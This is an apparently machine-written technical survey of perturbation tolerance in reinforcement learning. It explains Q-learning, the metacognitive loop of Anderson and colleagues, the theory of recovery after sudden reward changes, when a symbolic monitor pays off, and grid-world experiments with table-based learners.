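# Perturbation tolerance in reinforcement learning: combining neural value learning with symbolic monitoring

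## Reinforcement learning, perturbations and monitors

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. It has produced strong players of board and video games, and controllers for industrial heating systems and experimental fusion reactors. Most of its methods assume the world will keep working as it did during training. When the world changes, an agent that has mastered its task may fail for thousands of steps before it finds a new way to succeed.

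Perturbation tolerance is the ability to recover quickly from such a change. Since the mid-2000s, one line of research has tried to improve it by giving the learner a separate monitor. The monitor compares events with explicit expectations. When they differ, it changes how the agent acts or learns.

### Learning values in a table

At each step, an agent is in some state (in a maze, the square it occupies), takes an action (a move up, down, left or right) and receives a reward, a number that may be zero or negative. Its policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The agent tries to learn a policy that maximizes the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. The usual mathematical model of this, the Markov decision process, also requires that the rewards and the effects of actions stay fixed over time. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning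 Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, studies agents in environments where these can change.

Q-learning is one of the basic methods. For every state *s* and action *a* it keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the discounted reward that the agent can collect by taking *a* in *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. In the simplest version these estimates fill a table. A grid of 8 by 8 squares with four moves needs 256 entries. After each step, one-step Q-learning corrects a single entry:

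Q(*s*, *a*) ← Q(*s*, *a*) + α [ *r* + γ max Q(*s′*, *b*) − Q(*s*, *a*) ]

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received, *s′* is the state it has reached, and max Q(*s′*, *b*) is the highest value in the table for any action *b* in that state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the old estimate. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the new estimate of the action's value, based on this step, and the old one in the table.

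*The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) used α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 in the founding experiments on monitored learners. Suppose that, with these settings, the table gives a value of 4 to moving right from a square. The agent moves right, receives no reward, and lands on a square whose best action has a value of 10. The new estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the error is 5. The update adds half of this error to the entry, raising it from 4 to 6.5. If the same thing happens again, the entry rises to 7.75, then to 8.375, and so on towards 9. Each update changes only one entry, so the effect of a reward spreads backwards through the table one square at a time, as the agent happens to pass.

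An agent that always took the action with the highest value would never find out whether the others had improved. Most Q-learners therefore have an exploration rate, ε, the probability of taking a random action instead. Anderson and colleagues normally set it at 0.05. With four moves available, the agent then takes any particular move with a low value in the table about once in 80 visits to the square.

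### Networks in place of tables

A table works for 64 squares but is impractical for camera images, where the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes in a state and computes a value for each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the square of the same prediction error. Two additions help keep training stable. A replay buffer stores past steps, and the network trains on random samples from it so that its training data doesn't all come from one stretch of similar experience. A target network, a copy of the main network that changes less often, supplies the value of the next state.

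Switching from a table to a network affects recovery a good deal. Correcting one table entry leaves the other 255 unchanged, but correcting a network shifts parameters that many states share. Sharing parameters lets the network give sensible values to states it hasn't been trained on, but it also means that learning about one altered door can damage the estimates for rooms that haven't changed. In severe cases, known as catastrophic forgetting, training on new data ruins what the network had learned from the old. The replay buffer also makes recovery harder, because after a change it is full of experience from the old environment.

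Actor-critic methods learn a policy directly, whereas Q-learning picks the action with the highest learned value. The policy is usually a network, called the actor, that gives each action a probability. A second estimator, the critic, predicts how much reward the agent should collect from each state. Training raises the probability of actions that turn out better than the critic predicted and lowers it for those that turn out worse. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the most common version in work on changed environments. It limits how far a single update can move the action probabilities, and it learns from fresh experience, without a replay buffer.

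The main responses available to the 2006 monitors were raising ε and erasing the table of action values. PPO in its usual form has neither an ε nor such a table. It explores through the actor's action probabilities, which tend to concentrate on fewer actions as training succeeds. Success with a table-based Q-learner therefore doesn't automatically carry over to an actor-critic agent.

Either kind of agent may also learn a world model, which predicts the next state and reward, and use it to plan or to generate experience for training. A world model can be a neural network or a set of explicit rules.

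### What counts as a perturbation

Anderson and colleagues define a perturbation as any change, in the world or in the system itself, that affects the agent's performance. A moved reward, a worn motor and a sensor that has drifted out of calibration are all perturbations. Perturbation tolerance is the ability to quickly re-establish the desired or expected level of performance. Anderson and Perlis gave almost the same definitions a year earlier in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*.

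The term extends the idea of "elaboration tolerance", which the computer scientist John McCarthy (2003) describes in *Elaboration Tolerance* as the ability to accept changes to a representation of facts "without having to start all over". His test case is an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Textbook programs represent each situation by three digits, for the missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, and search for a path from 331 to 000. If the puzzle is changed so that there is one oar on each bank and the boat needs both oars to carry two people, a human reader can carry on with the new information. A programmer has to rebuild the representation, because the three digits have no place for an oar.

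Much the same is true of a table of action values. One short sentence can say that the reward has moved to the other corner, but no single entry in the table records where the reward is. That information is spread across 256 numbers, which the learner has to correct by moving around the environment.

McCarthy was writing about formal, symbolic systems. Anderson and colleagues broadened his idea because an agent may have other parts besides a formal reasoner, and may need to alter them to cope with a change. Their version also shifts the emphasis from how easily a representation can accommodate a change to how quickly performance recovers.

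### Shortcut, delta and barrier changes

Research on open worlds, meaning environments whose rules can change without warning, calls a sudden change of this kind a novelty. Balloch, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *NovGrid*, a grid-world test environment, sort novelties by what they do to the length of the best solution:

- A shortcut change makes the best solution shorter. A door that needed a key now opens without one.
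- A delta change leaves its length about the same. A door that opened with the yellow key now opens only with the blue one.
- A barrier change makes it longer. A door that needed one key now needs two.

These categories describe changes to the task, and they can be a poor guide to how badly the old policy fails. A delta change may stop the agent completely at the door, although the new task is no harder than the old one. After a shortcut change, the old policy often works exactly as before. The agent fetches a key it no longer needs, opens the door and collects its usual reward, and it gets no sign that a better route exists. The category also depends on the direction of the change. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) uses lava that becomes harmless as a shortcut and lava that becomes deadly as a barrier.

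"Barrier" has a second meaning in this literature. Anderson and colleagues (2006) define a "barrier perturbation" as an obstacle that stops all progress until the system deals with it explicitly, as when a dialogue program receives the request "Send the Metro to Boston" and doesn't know the word "Metro". They add that none of the changes in their reinforcement-learning experiments were of this kind, because a learner that keeps exploring will adjust eventually. By the same reasoning, a door that needs a second key, which Balloch and colleagues count as a barrier change, isn't necessarily a barrier perturbation as Anderson and colleagues define it.

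Balloch and colleagues kept the agent's mission and its reward for reaching the goal fixed and changed the objects or the effects of actions, while Anderson and colleagues kept the grid fixed and changed the rewards. Because the changes differ, fast recovery in one setting is weak evidence of fast recovery in the other.

### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis proposed a monitor called the metacognitive loop, which has three steps: note that something is wrong, assess it, and guide a response into place. In *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, Schmill, Oates and colleagues illustrate it with someone who has always lived in the desert and suddenly finds themselves on a skating rink. They notice that their usual walk produces strange sensations in their legs, and they work out what has changed. Then they slow down, take more care, and start learning to walk on ice.

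An anomaly is a departure from an expectation, so a machine needs expectations in order to note anomalies. The agent might expect a certain reward on a certain square, or a sensor reading that rises at a certain rate. Anderson and colleagues describe a robot vehicle in a desert race that ran into a fence its sensors couldn't detect and kept trying to drive forward until its operators shut it down to save the motors. If the vehicle had checked whether driving forward was actually moving it forward, it would have noticed the problem without having to detect the fence.

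In the assessment step, the monitor estimates how serious and urgent the anomaly is and what probably caused it. In the guidance step, it picks a response, carries it out and checks whether it worked. If it didn't, the monitor can try the next response, request help, or move the agent to another task. The monitor doesn't need a complete diagnosis. After three unexpected rewards in a row, the simplest monitor of 2006 discarded everything the agent had learned, without diagnosing the cause.

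Anomalies and perturbations don't always coincide. In a world with some randomness, a run of bad luck can violate an expectation and trigger a false alarm even though nothing has changed. The monitor can also miss a real change, because a change in a part of the world that the agent avoids produces no anomaly. Anderson and colleagues accept this limitation because the world is too large to monitor in full, while an agent's own performance can be summarized by a few quantities that are easy to track.

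### What makes a monitor symbolic

A monitor is symbolic if its expectations and responses are rules, logical formulas or named facts that a person can read and edit one by one. The metacognitive loop began as a symbolic monitor. Anderson and Perlis built it on active logic, a formalism in which beliefs are formulas and reasoning proceeds in numbered time steps. If a belief and its negation are both present at one step, a rule adds a formula at the next step recording that they conflict. Other rules can then act on that formula, for instance by setting both beliefs aside.

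Monitors for reinforcement learners vary widely in how much they can express. The three-unexpected-rewards rule counts as a symbolic monitor because people can read and edit it, but it consists only of a comparison and a counter, so it cannot represent the difference between a moved reward and a broken sensor.

Schmill and colleagues describe a richer monitor, which links three networks of named concepts: indications, failures and responses. Suppose a Q-learner steps onto a square where it expects a reward. Its position readings change as predicted, but no reward arrives. The monitor registers "reward not received", which points to either a sensor failure or a model error. Model error is linked to a more specific possibility, that the learner's values no longer fit the world. The monitor uses probabilities attached to the concepts to pass belief along these links. It then ranks the possible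 responses by expected cost, the cost of a response multiplied by the probability that it will not fix the problem. This mixture of symbolic concepts and numerical weighing is common in later designs.

Other monitors use rules about the world. WorldCloner, the system in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty*, learns rules about features such as an object's type and colour or whether a door is locked, and pairs them with a neural policy. A full planner, at the far end of the range, already includes the expected result in its description of each action.

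### Measuring recovery

Raw reward is a poor measure of performance when a change in the world alters how much reward is available. Anderson and colleagues therefore divided the agent's average reward per step, over a window of 200 steps, by the average that an optimal policy would earn in the same world. In their grids, the optimal average ranged from 1.43 to 5.69 per step, so an agent earning 1.0 per step would score 70 percent at the low end and 18 percent at the high end. An agent's score can fall while its reward stays the same, if the world now offers more. An agent cannot score 100 percent while it keeps taking random actions.

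Two further measures describe a recovery. Recovery time is the number of steps in the changed environment before performance settles at a new level, and final performance is that level. Balloch and colleagues call recovery time adaptive efficiency, and *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* sets the threshold at 95 percent of the agent's maximum on the changed task. In a demonstration by Balloch and colleagues, a PPO agent trained for 500,000 steps to open a door with one of two keys, after which only the other key worked. The agent needed about 300,000 more steps to settle, at a reward of about 0.8, lower than before the change.

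Recovery time can mislead on its own because it measures how long the agent takes to reach its final performance level, whether that level is good or bad. In the dissertation's lava experiments, the exploration methods ICM and GIRL tied for the shortest recovery time after the lava became harmless, about 20,500 steps, although neither found the new route consistently. Their old route still worked, so they had almost nothing to recover from. The measure also left out every run that failed to settle on both tasks, which makes a method that recovers quickly but unreliably look better than it is.

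Anderson and colleagues mostly reported a single figure, the average share of the ideal over the 10,000 steps after the change. A quick recovery and a high final level both raise this average, so it can be the same for an agent that recovers quickly but settles at a low level and one that recovers slowly but settles at a high level.

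## Theory: why value learners recover slowly and when a monitor pays

Q-learning is proven to eventually find the best policy in a fixed environment, and later work extends the proof to environments that vary. None of these results bounds how long recovery takes after an abrupt change. A simple calculation from the update rule shows why recovery can be slow, and extending it gives the conditions under which a monitor is worth having.

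### What the proofs guarantee

Watkins and Dayan (1992) proved in *Q-Learning* that the values in the table converge, with probability 1, to the true values of acting optimally. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. It also requires the learning rates for each entry to add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number, so the rates must shrink. A rate of 1/*n* on the *n*th visit meets both conditions on the rates, but a constant rate of 0.5 fails the second because every visit adds 0.25 to the sum of squares. The theorem also assumes a table, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

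Shrinking rates let the estimates settle when outcomes are random, but they slow recovery. At a rate of 1/*n*, an entry is the plain average of everything the agent has experienced there. If a move has given a reward of 10 on a hundred visits and then starts to give −10, the agent needs another hundred visits to bring the average down to zero, whereas at a constant rate of 0.5 it needs one. Anderson and colleagues used a constant rate, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions but corrects the estimates much faster.

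*ε-MDPs* (Szita, Takács and Lörincz, 2002) relaxes the requirement that the world be fixed by letting the transition probabilities vary from step to step, provided they stay within a small distance ε of those in an unchanging base world. (This ε is not the exploration rate.) The paper proves that Q-learning's error is, in the limit, at most 2γ*M*ε/(1 − γ), where *M* is the gap between the highest and lowest optimal action values in the base world. With γ = 0.9, that is 18*M*ε. In a grid with a reward of 10 and a penalty of −10, *M* is 20, so an ε of 0.01 allows an error of up to 3.6. Two squares from the reward, the right move is worth 9 and a move in the wrong direction 7.29. This difference of 1.71 is smaller than the allowed error, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the agent heads the right way.

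Anderson and colleagues cite this result as showing that Q-learning finds near-optimal policies "if the world changes slowly". The theorem limits how far the world can vary from the base, whatever the speed, so it allows changes at every step that stay close to the base but not a slow drift that ends up far away. It also requires the average reward for each action to stay fixed, whereas every change in the 2006 experiments was a change in rewards. Szita and colleagues do report near-optimal performance after "considerable and sudden changes", but for a different algorithm, event-learning, combined with a special controller.

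*Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) comes closer to covering an abrupt change. Its theorem allows both rewards and transitions to vary and requires the variation to be small only in the limit, so it covers any finite number of large changes. If the world changes once and then stays fixed, the new world can serve as the base, and Q-learning with suitably shrinking learning rates converges to its optimal values. But the theorem doesn't bound how long recovery takes, which could be a thousand steps or a billion. Csáji and Monostori list finite-time bounds among the problems for future research.

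### Attraction to a lost reward

Suppose a Q-learner has mastered a grid with a reward of 10 in one corner, and the reward suddenly becomes −10. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor 0.9 and the exploration rate 0.05, as in the 2006 experiments. To keep the arithmetic short, the example ends each episode at the corner and ignores moves into walls.

Before the change, the move into the corner has a value of 10, the move before it 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the one before that 8.1. After the change, the agent walks into the corner as usual and receives −10. The error is −10 − 10 = −20, and adding half of it to the old value lowers the value of the last move to 0. No other value changes on that trip, because each earlier move led to a square whose best value had not yet changed.

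On the next approach, the agent takes the move that used to be worth 9 and arrives beside the corner. The update uses the best value in that square. Entering the corner is now worth 0, but turning back is still worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, because the squares behind the agent have kept their old values. The new estimate is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, and the move's stored value goes halfway towards it, from 9 to 8.145.

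| Move | Before the change | After the first penalty | After the next approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the corner | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Towards the corner from two squares away | 9 | 9 | 8.145 |
| Towards the corner from three squares away | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The agent has therefore learned not to enter the corner from that square, but almost all the other entries in the table still lead it there. A corner has two neighbouring squares, each with its own entry for the last move, so the agent may have to take the penalty once from each side. This fits the observation by Anderson and colleagues that their learner visits a reward at most twice after it turns negative, except by chance.

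The agent loses little from the two penalties and more from the time it then spends wandering around the corner. The squares nearby have high values because they used to lead to a reward, but now they mostly lead to one another. If two neighbouring squares both have a best value of *v* and moving between them brings no reward, each update replaces *v* with *v* + 0.5 × (0.9*v* − *v*) = 0.95*v*. It takes 14 such updates to halve one entry, and dozens of entries need to fall. Anderson and colleagues call these squares, which attract the agent although they contain no reward, "non-rewarding transitional attractors".

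### Rewards hidden by avoidance

The opposite change is harder to discover. Suppose a corner that used to hold a penalty now holds a reward. The agent has learned to avoid the corner, so it will enter only through a random move.

In an 8 by 8 grid with two reward squares, Anderson and colleagues put the agent back on one of the other 62 squares at random after each reward. Two of those squares are next to the corner. Counting only the first move after a restart, the chance of entering it is

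2/62 × 0.05 × 1/4 ≈ 0.0004

or about one in 2,500. The three factors are the chance of starting next to the corner, the chance of a random move, and the chance that the random move goes the right way. Anderson and colleagues give a fuller formula that also counts random moves later in the trip. They don't solve it, but conclude that the total is low.

An agent that keeps collecting a reward of 10 in the opposite corner needs about seven steps per trip, so it restarts about 1,400 times in 10,000 steps. Counting only the first move after each restart, it has a little over a 40 percent chance of finding the new reward in that time. One discovery may not be enough. If the agent met the old penalty only once in training, the entry for that move is −5, and finding a reward of 10 there raises it to 2.5. The 13-step walk to the opposite corner is worth 10 × 0.9¹² ≈ 2.8, so the agent will still prefer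 that walk. It has to happen to enter from the same side a second time before its policy changes.

More exploration would help. The theory on how much an agent needs mostly concerns bandits, which are simpler problems where the agent repeatedly chooses among actions and its choice doesn't affect what situation it faces next. Good bandit algorithms soon concentrate on the best actions, and Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, point out that they can then miss changes in the others. Their method adds scheduled forced exploration and a statistical change detector to an ordinary bandit algorithm. With four actions and an exploration frequency of 5 percent, it would try each action once, let the algorithm choose freely for 76 rounds, and repeat. For each action, the detector tries splitting the record of rewards in two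 at every possible point, and declares a change if two separate averages fit the record much better than one. When it does, the method erases everything the algorithm has learned and starts again.

This does bound the detection time. For changes above a given size, the number of observations needed grows only logarithmically with the length of the run and the inverse of the permitted false-alarm probability. The changes must also be far enough apart for the detector to collect those observations. Halving the size of a change roughly quadruples the number needed.

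The same approach would take far more steps in a maze. The grid has 256 combinations of square and move, so checking each one once, with 5 percent of steps for exploration, takes 5,120 steps, not counting those needed to walk to each square. Anderson and colleagues suggest a version that takes fewer steps, in which the monitor triggers a directed search only after it has noted an anomaly. That helps an agent whose old reward has gone, but not an agent that still collects its old reward and avoids the corner where a better reward is available.

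### Repairing the old values or starting again

Erasing the table sets every entry to zero, so no old value draws the agent back to the lost reward or keeps it away from the new one. But the agent also loses all the values that were still correct.

*The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) gives a theoretical reason why restarting may sometimes be better than repairing. It studies how much computation a program needs to keep its value estimates up to date when it receives an exact description of each change and so doesn't need to explore. Each change is as small as possible, shifting some probability from one next state to another for one action in one state. In the worst case, the average time per change is nearly proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the number of steps in an episode. The proof assumes the strong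 exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Adding a new action to a state is much easier to handle.

A perfect diagnosis therefore doesn't guarantee an easy repair. But this is a worst-case result, and ordinary problems can be much easier. Csáji and Monostori tested a Q-learning scheduler that assigned a few dozen jobs to 20 resources, such as machines. Partway through, a resource broke down or became available, or a job arrived or was cancelled. Continuing from the outdated values worked much better than starting from scratch.

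The difference probably depends on how much of the old learning remains useful. Losing one machine out of 20 leaves most of a schedule intact, whereas swapping a reward and a penalty in opposite corners of a grid reverses the best direction in every square. This is the theoretical case for the assessment step in the metacognitive loop, because a monitor that responds to every anomaly in the same way will sometimes discard good values and sometimes keep bad ones.

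### When a monitor pays

Anderson and colleagues turn this into a simple account of costs and benefits. Let *P* be the total performance of the learner without a monitor over some period. With a monitor, the learner makes *D* true detections, each of which improves performance by *V* on average, and suffers *F* false alarms, each of which costs *I*. Its total performance is then

*P* + *D* × *V* − *F* × *I*

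This is greater than *P* whenever *D* × *V* > *F* × *I*, meaning that true detections times their value exceed false alarms times their harm. *V* and *I* are each the area between the performance curves with and without the intervention. A missed change adds nothing to either side of the inequality.

For example, suppose the world changes four times in 100,000 steps, and we measure performance in steps' worth of ideal reward. The monitor detects three of the changes, and each detection saves 2,000 steps. It also raises five false alarms, each of which loses 800 steps because the agent has to relearn its task. The monitor therefore saves 6,000 steps and loses 4,000, for a net gain of 2,000. If the world changed only once and the monitor still raised five false alarms, it would save at most 2,000 steps and lose 4,000, so the agent would do better without it.

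The condition can also be written in terms of how often an alarm is right:

*D*/(*D* + *F*) > *I*/(*I* + *V*)

With the numbers above, the right-hand side is 800/2,800, so the monitor is worth using even if most of its alarms are false, as long as more than 29 percent are true. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026), an overview presented at the AAAI conference, describes a similar case in a real system that turns text into mathematical equations. The system flagged possible errors with a precision of only 0.488, yet reached an accuracy of 0.877 on the overall problem. When it flagged an error, it called on a stronger language model, so a false alarm led to little more than an unnecessary call, which is much less harmful than mistakenly erasing a policy.

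The averages in the condition can hide important differences. After a small change, the best response may be to do nothing, so a drastic response can have negative value even when the detection is correct. *V* also depends on the learner, because the monitor can prevent little loss if the learner recovers quickly by itself.

### Counting the monitor's own resources

A monitor also uses computing time and memory. To account for this, Anderson and colleagues divide total performance by the resources used, *R*, and multiply by *Q*, the value of a unit of performance relative to a unit of resources. The full formula is (*P* − *F* × *I* + *D* × *V*) × *Q*/*R*.

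Anderson and colleagues illustrate the idea with two systems. The first produces 1 unit of performance from 1 unit of resources, and the second produces 2 units from 10. Performance is worth $1.00 per unit, and resources cost $0.10 per unit. On efficiency alone, the first system is better by 5 to 1, but they argue that the ratio should be 1 to 2 in favour of the second because a unit of performance is worth ten times as much as a unit of resources.

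The formula doesn't give a ratio of 1 to 2. With *Q* = 10, the smaller system scores 1 × 10/1 = 10 and the larger one scores 2 × 10/10 = 2, so the ratio is still 5 to 1. *Q* multiplies both scores by the same number, so it can't change which system scores higher. The 1 to 2 ratio compares their performance without accounting for resources.

Subtracting the cost of resources does what the formula was meant to do. The smaller system is worth $1.00 − $0.10 = $0.90 and the larger one $2.00 − $1.00 = $1.00, so the larger one is slightly better. If resources cost $0.15 per unit, the values become $0.85 and $0.50, and the smaller one is better. The two break even at about 11 cents per unit. For a monitor, the corrected condition is that *D* × *V* − *F* × *I*, converted into money, must exceed the price of the extra resources. The monitors of 2006 needed almost no extra computation, so the simpler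 condition was enough for them.

### Monitoring the agent or the world

The metacognitive loop mainly monitors the agent's own performance, which is easier to track than a large and changing world. Anderson and colleagues add that the monitor will detect any change that affects performance, and they see no reason to use resources on detecting changes that don't. Once something has gone wrong, the agent can inspect the world with a specific question to answer and a much smaller area to search.

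They also see an advantage in monitoring over constant exploration. An agent that always explores keeps taking some actions it expects to be worse, while a monitored agent could follow its best policy until an anomaly appears. This matters most where random actions are dangerous or where the policy is fixed after training. A fixed policy won't adjust by itself, so a problem will persist until something else intervenes.

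The weak point is the claim that a change without any effect on performance isn't worth noticing. This holds only if the change makes no difference to what the agent could achieve. Suppose a door no longer needs a key, but the agent keeps fetching it when it could do better by skipping it. Reward, time to reward and average reward all stay as expected, so a monitor that tracks them will miss the change, however sensitive it is. The agent's share of the ideal reward has fallen, but it can't calculate that share without already knowing about the better route. Anderson and colleagues note that imperfect knowledge is a problem for other approaches too.

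Research on bandits offers some evidence for checking the world more directly. An earlier general-purpose method, MASTER, looked for violations of the learner's own performance guarantee, a form of self-monitoring. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, its thresholds are so strict that it can't detect changes in runs of practical length, and a recently discovered error invalidates the published proof of its guarantees. Their own method checks the rewards of deliberately sampled actions, and it outperformed MASTER and the other methods they tested across nine kinds of bandit problem. This shows that an agent's performance can be a poor signal of change even in very simple problems, but not that self-monitoring is a bad idea in general, since the fault may lie in MASTER's particular thresholds.

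### The case for symbolic monitors

Recent arguments for symbolic monitoring start from similar failures. In *Metacognitive AI*, one of the motivating examples that Wei, Shakarian and colleagues (2024) give is a reinforcement-learning model that needs retraining after slight changes in its environment. They propose a second function that assesses the main model and can correct its output, change the model, or switch to an alternative. Explicit knowledge about the domain would help this function identify errors. For example, a neural network may place an object in two places at once with no sign that the output is impossible. A rule against this can flag the error, and a person can read the rule to see why it raised an alarm.

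Shakarian adds that rules can combine several kinds of warning sign, including the output of a model trained to predict errors, disagreement among models trained for the same task, written criticism from a language model, and conflicts with known constraints. For reinforcement learning, rules about the world may also help with unseen gains. If a rule states that a door is locked and the agent sees it open, the monitor can detect an anomaly even though no reward has been lost. This works only if the agent looks at the door and the monitor has a rule about it.

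Someone or something must supply those rules. The simplest monitors largely avoid this difficulty, because a Q-learner can collect its own expected rewards and waiting times as it goes, but the difficulty is serious for richer expectations. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a satellite that turned its dish away from Earth to look at a star and could no longer receive the command to turn back. They argue that an expectation of frequent contact with Earth might have saved it. But the engineers who forgot the return command might have forgotten the expectation too. The best answer is that a few general expectations, such as staying in contact or making forward progress, are easier to foresee than every possible failure, though they reveal less about the cause. Wei and colleagues concede that creating the symbolic structures is still a major challenge, whether a program learns them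 from data or takes them from common-sense knowledge.

Raja, Leshchenko and Kim (2023), in *Leveraging Conflict to Bridge Cognitive Reasoning and Generative Algorithms*, propose drawing expectations from both a database of explicit knowledge and a generative model that predicts what the agent should observe next. If an observation conflicts with the prediction, the agent looks again before starting any computationally intensive reasoning, which should remove some false alarms. The generative model reduces the work of writing expectations by hand, but people can't read it rule by rule, and it may be wrong after the world changes. The position paper reports no experiments and leaves open how often the agent should check for conflicts and how it should choose a response.

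Good detection doesn't guarantee better performance either. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) proves necessary and sufficient conditions for error-correcting rules to improve a model, along with limits on what such rules can do. One consequence, according to Shakarian's overview, is that a rule may identify errors very accurately and still not lead to a correction that raises the model's overall accuracy. Knowing that an answer is wrong doesn't settle which of the others is right. Similarly, an agent whose monitor has correctly flagged a lost reward still has to find out where to go instead.

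A correct alarm is also no use if it doesn't affect what the agent does. In *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, Xie (2026) added three learned self-monitoring modules to a reinforcement-learning agent in predator-and-prey environments, some of which changed over time. The modules brought no statistically significant benefit across 20 random seeds, and the agent's decisions didn't depend on their outputs. When Xie built the modules into the decision process, the agent still didn't significantly outperform one without self-monitoring. The modules were neural, so this result isn't direct evidence against symbolic rules. According to Shakarian, most work on symbolic monitoring concerns perception or the output of language models, and very little concerns controlling how a system uses its resources.

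## Experiments on table-based learners with a metacognitive loop

In 2006 Anderson and colleagues attached five versions of the metacognitive loop to the same table-based Q-learner and suddenly changed the rewards in its world. All five versions respond after three anomalies, but they differ in what counts as an anomaly and in how they respond. Some erase the table of values, some raise the exploration rate, and one chooses between the two.

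### The grid and its 22 changes

The agent moved around an 8 by 8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. It began with every value at zero and took 10,000 steps, enough to learn a very good but imperfect policy. Then the rewards changed without warning, and the agent took another 10,000 steps.

The agent started in one of six worlds, with reward pairs (10, −10), (25, 5), (35, 15), (19, 21), (15, 35) and (5, 25). The second world came from the same list, except that (−10, 10) replaced (10, −10), and a world that began as (19, 21) could switch to (21, 19). Anderson and colleagues counted 22 different changes, excluding duplicates, then ran each one 20 times and averaged the results.

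They chose such a small world because they expected recovery to get harder as worlds became more complex, so trouble in a simple grid would suggest that the problem is common. They also argue that a grid is only a set of states and transitions, so the same table could describe a treasure hunt with keys, ladders and locked doors. That's true of the table, but a treasure hunt may have only one route to the chest, while a grid offers many routes to each corner. The experiments also changed only the rewards, not the effects of a move.

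Anderson and colleagues measured performance against ideal rewards that are only approximate. In the (25, 5) world, discounting makes the larger reward preferable even from a square next to the smaller one, since 25 × 0.9¹² is about 7.1. The ideal of 3.57 per step is therefore 25 divided by the average distance of seven steps. But an agent that took the 5 whenever it started within four steps of it would restart sooner and average about 3.99 per step. This matters little when comparing two monitors in the same world, because both are measured against the same ideal, but more when comparing results across worlds.

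### Measuring the size of a change

Anderson and colleagues gave each change a degree, using the formula

degree = *T*/16 + 3*V*⁺ + *V*⁻

*T* is the number of squares where the best direction changes. *V*⁺ is the number of penalties that become rewards, and *V*⁻ the number of rewards that become penalties. A penalty that becomes a reward gets the larger weight because it is harder for the agent to discover.

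The change from (10, −10) to (−10, 10) reverses the best direction everywhere. Anderson and colleagues count all 64 squares, which gives 64/16 = 4. One penalty has become a reward, which adds 3, and one reward has become a penalty, which adds 1. The degree is 8, the highest in the set. A change from (25, 5) to (5, 25) also reverses every direction but leaves both signs alone, so it scores 4. The change from (19, 21) to (21, 19) scores 0. (Strictly, the eight squares midway between the corners should now point to the other one, which would add half a point.)

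Without a monitor, the Q-learner did worse as the degree rose, with a correlation of −0.85 across the 22 changes. After the change of degree 8, it took much longer to recover than it had taken to learn the first world from scratch. In *A Broad Vision for Intelligent Behavior*, Perlis, Cox and colleagues (2013) attribute this to the agent first having to "unlearn" the old rewards.

This is a rough guide, and the 2006 paper doesn't derive the formula's weights. A change from (10, −10) to (25, 5) scores 3 because a penalty has become a reward, but this learner's best policy doesn't change, since it should still walk to the first corner from every square.

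### A fresh start after three surprises

The simplest monitor erases the table if the agent does not receive the expected reward three times in a row. The agent then relearns the grid from scratch with the same settings.

This worked well after severe changes, since learning from an empty table should go much as it did the first time. The monitored learner performed about equally well after every kind of change, as expected of an agent that always starts again. The ratio of its performance to the unaided learner's rose with the degree of change, with a correlation of 0.79. Anderson and colleagues don't list the individual ratios, but they plot them on a scale that runs to 4.5, which suggests the largest gains were severalfold.

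Sign reversals still caused some delay. After one or two penalties, the agent avoids both corners, so it gets a third surprise only when a random move happens to take it into one. Until then, it wanders around using its old table.

Another weakness was that the monitored agent overreacted to small changes in reward. When (19, 21) becomes (21, 19), each reward differs from its expected value by 2, and after three such surprises the agent erases a table that is almost entirely correct. Ordinary learning would have corrected the values quickly. With a learning rate of 0.5, an entry of 21 for a move that now earns 19 falls to 20 after one visit and 19.5 after the next. The monitored agent instead had to relearn the whole grid, and for a while it did much worse than the unaided one.

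The rule applies even when rewards increase. When they change from (10, −10) to (25, 5), the agent receives 25 at its usual corner instead of the expected 10. After three such surprises, the monitor erases a policy that needed no correction.

Averaged over all 22 changes and all 10,000 steps that followed them, the simple monitor raised performance from 0.530 to 0.545.

### A more sensitive detector

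Anderson and colleagues built a monitor that also tracks time and average reward, to shorten the wait for a third anomaly. It registers an anomaly if a reward differs from its expected value, if the agent takes three times as long as expected to reach a reward, or if the average reward per step falls to 85 percent of the expected level. Like the simple monitor, it erases the table after three anomalies.

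An agent circling an empty corner now triggers alarms even if it never finds another reward. The sensitive monitor did better than the simple one after severe changes. After other changes it did no better, and perhaps slightly worse, because it also reacted to minor fluctuations. In some runs it went through three or four policies, although the world had changed only once. Overall it scored 0.546, almost the same as the simple monitor.

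Such false alarms can arise easily. The agent restarts on a random square, so a trip to the reward can take from 1 to 13 steps. It completes about 28 trips in 200 steps, and a rough calculation suggests that random starting squares alone would push its average reward down to 85 percent of normal around 3 percent of the time. (Anderson and colleagues used a 200-step window to plot performance, but they don't give the monitor's window.) A running average also changes slowly, so one unlucky stretch could cause all three anomalies.

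### Exploring more instead of starting again

The next two monitors kept the sensitive detector but changed the response. After three anomalies, both raised the exploration rate from 0.05 to 0.8. One held it there for 2,000 steps and then returned it to 0.05, while the other lowered it steadily to 0.05 over the same period. Neither erased the table, so the agent kept the values that were still correct while it explored what had changed.

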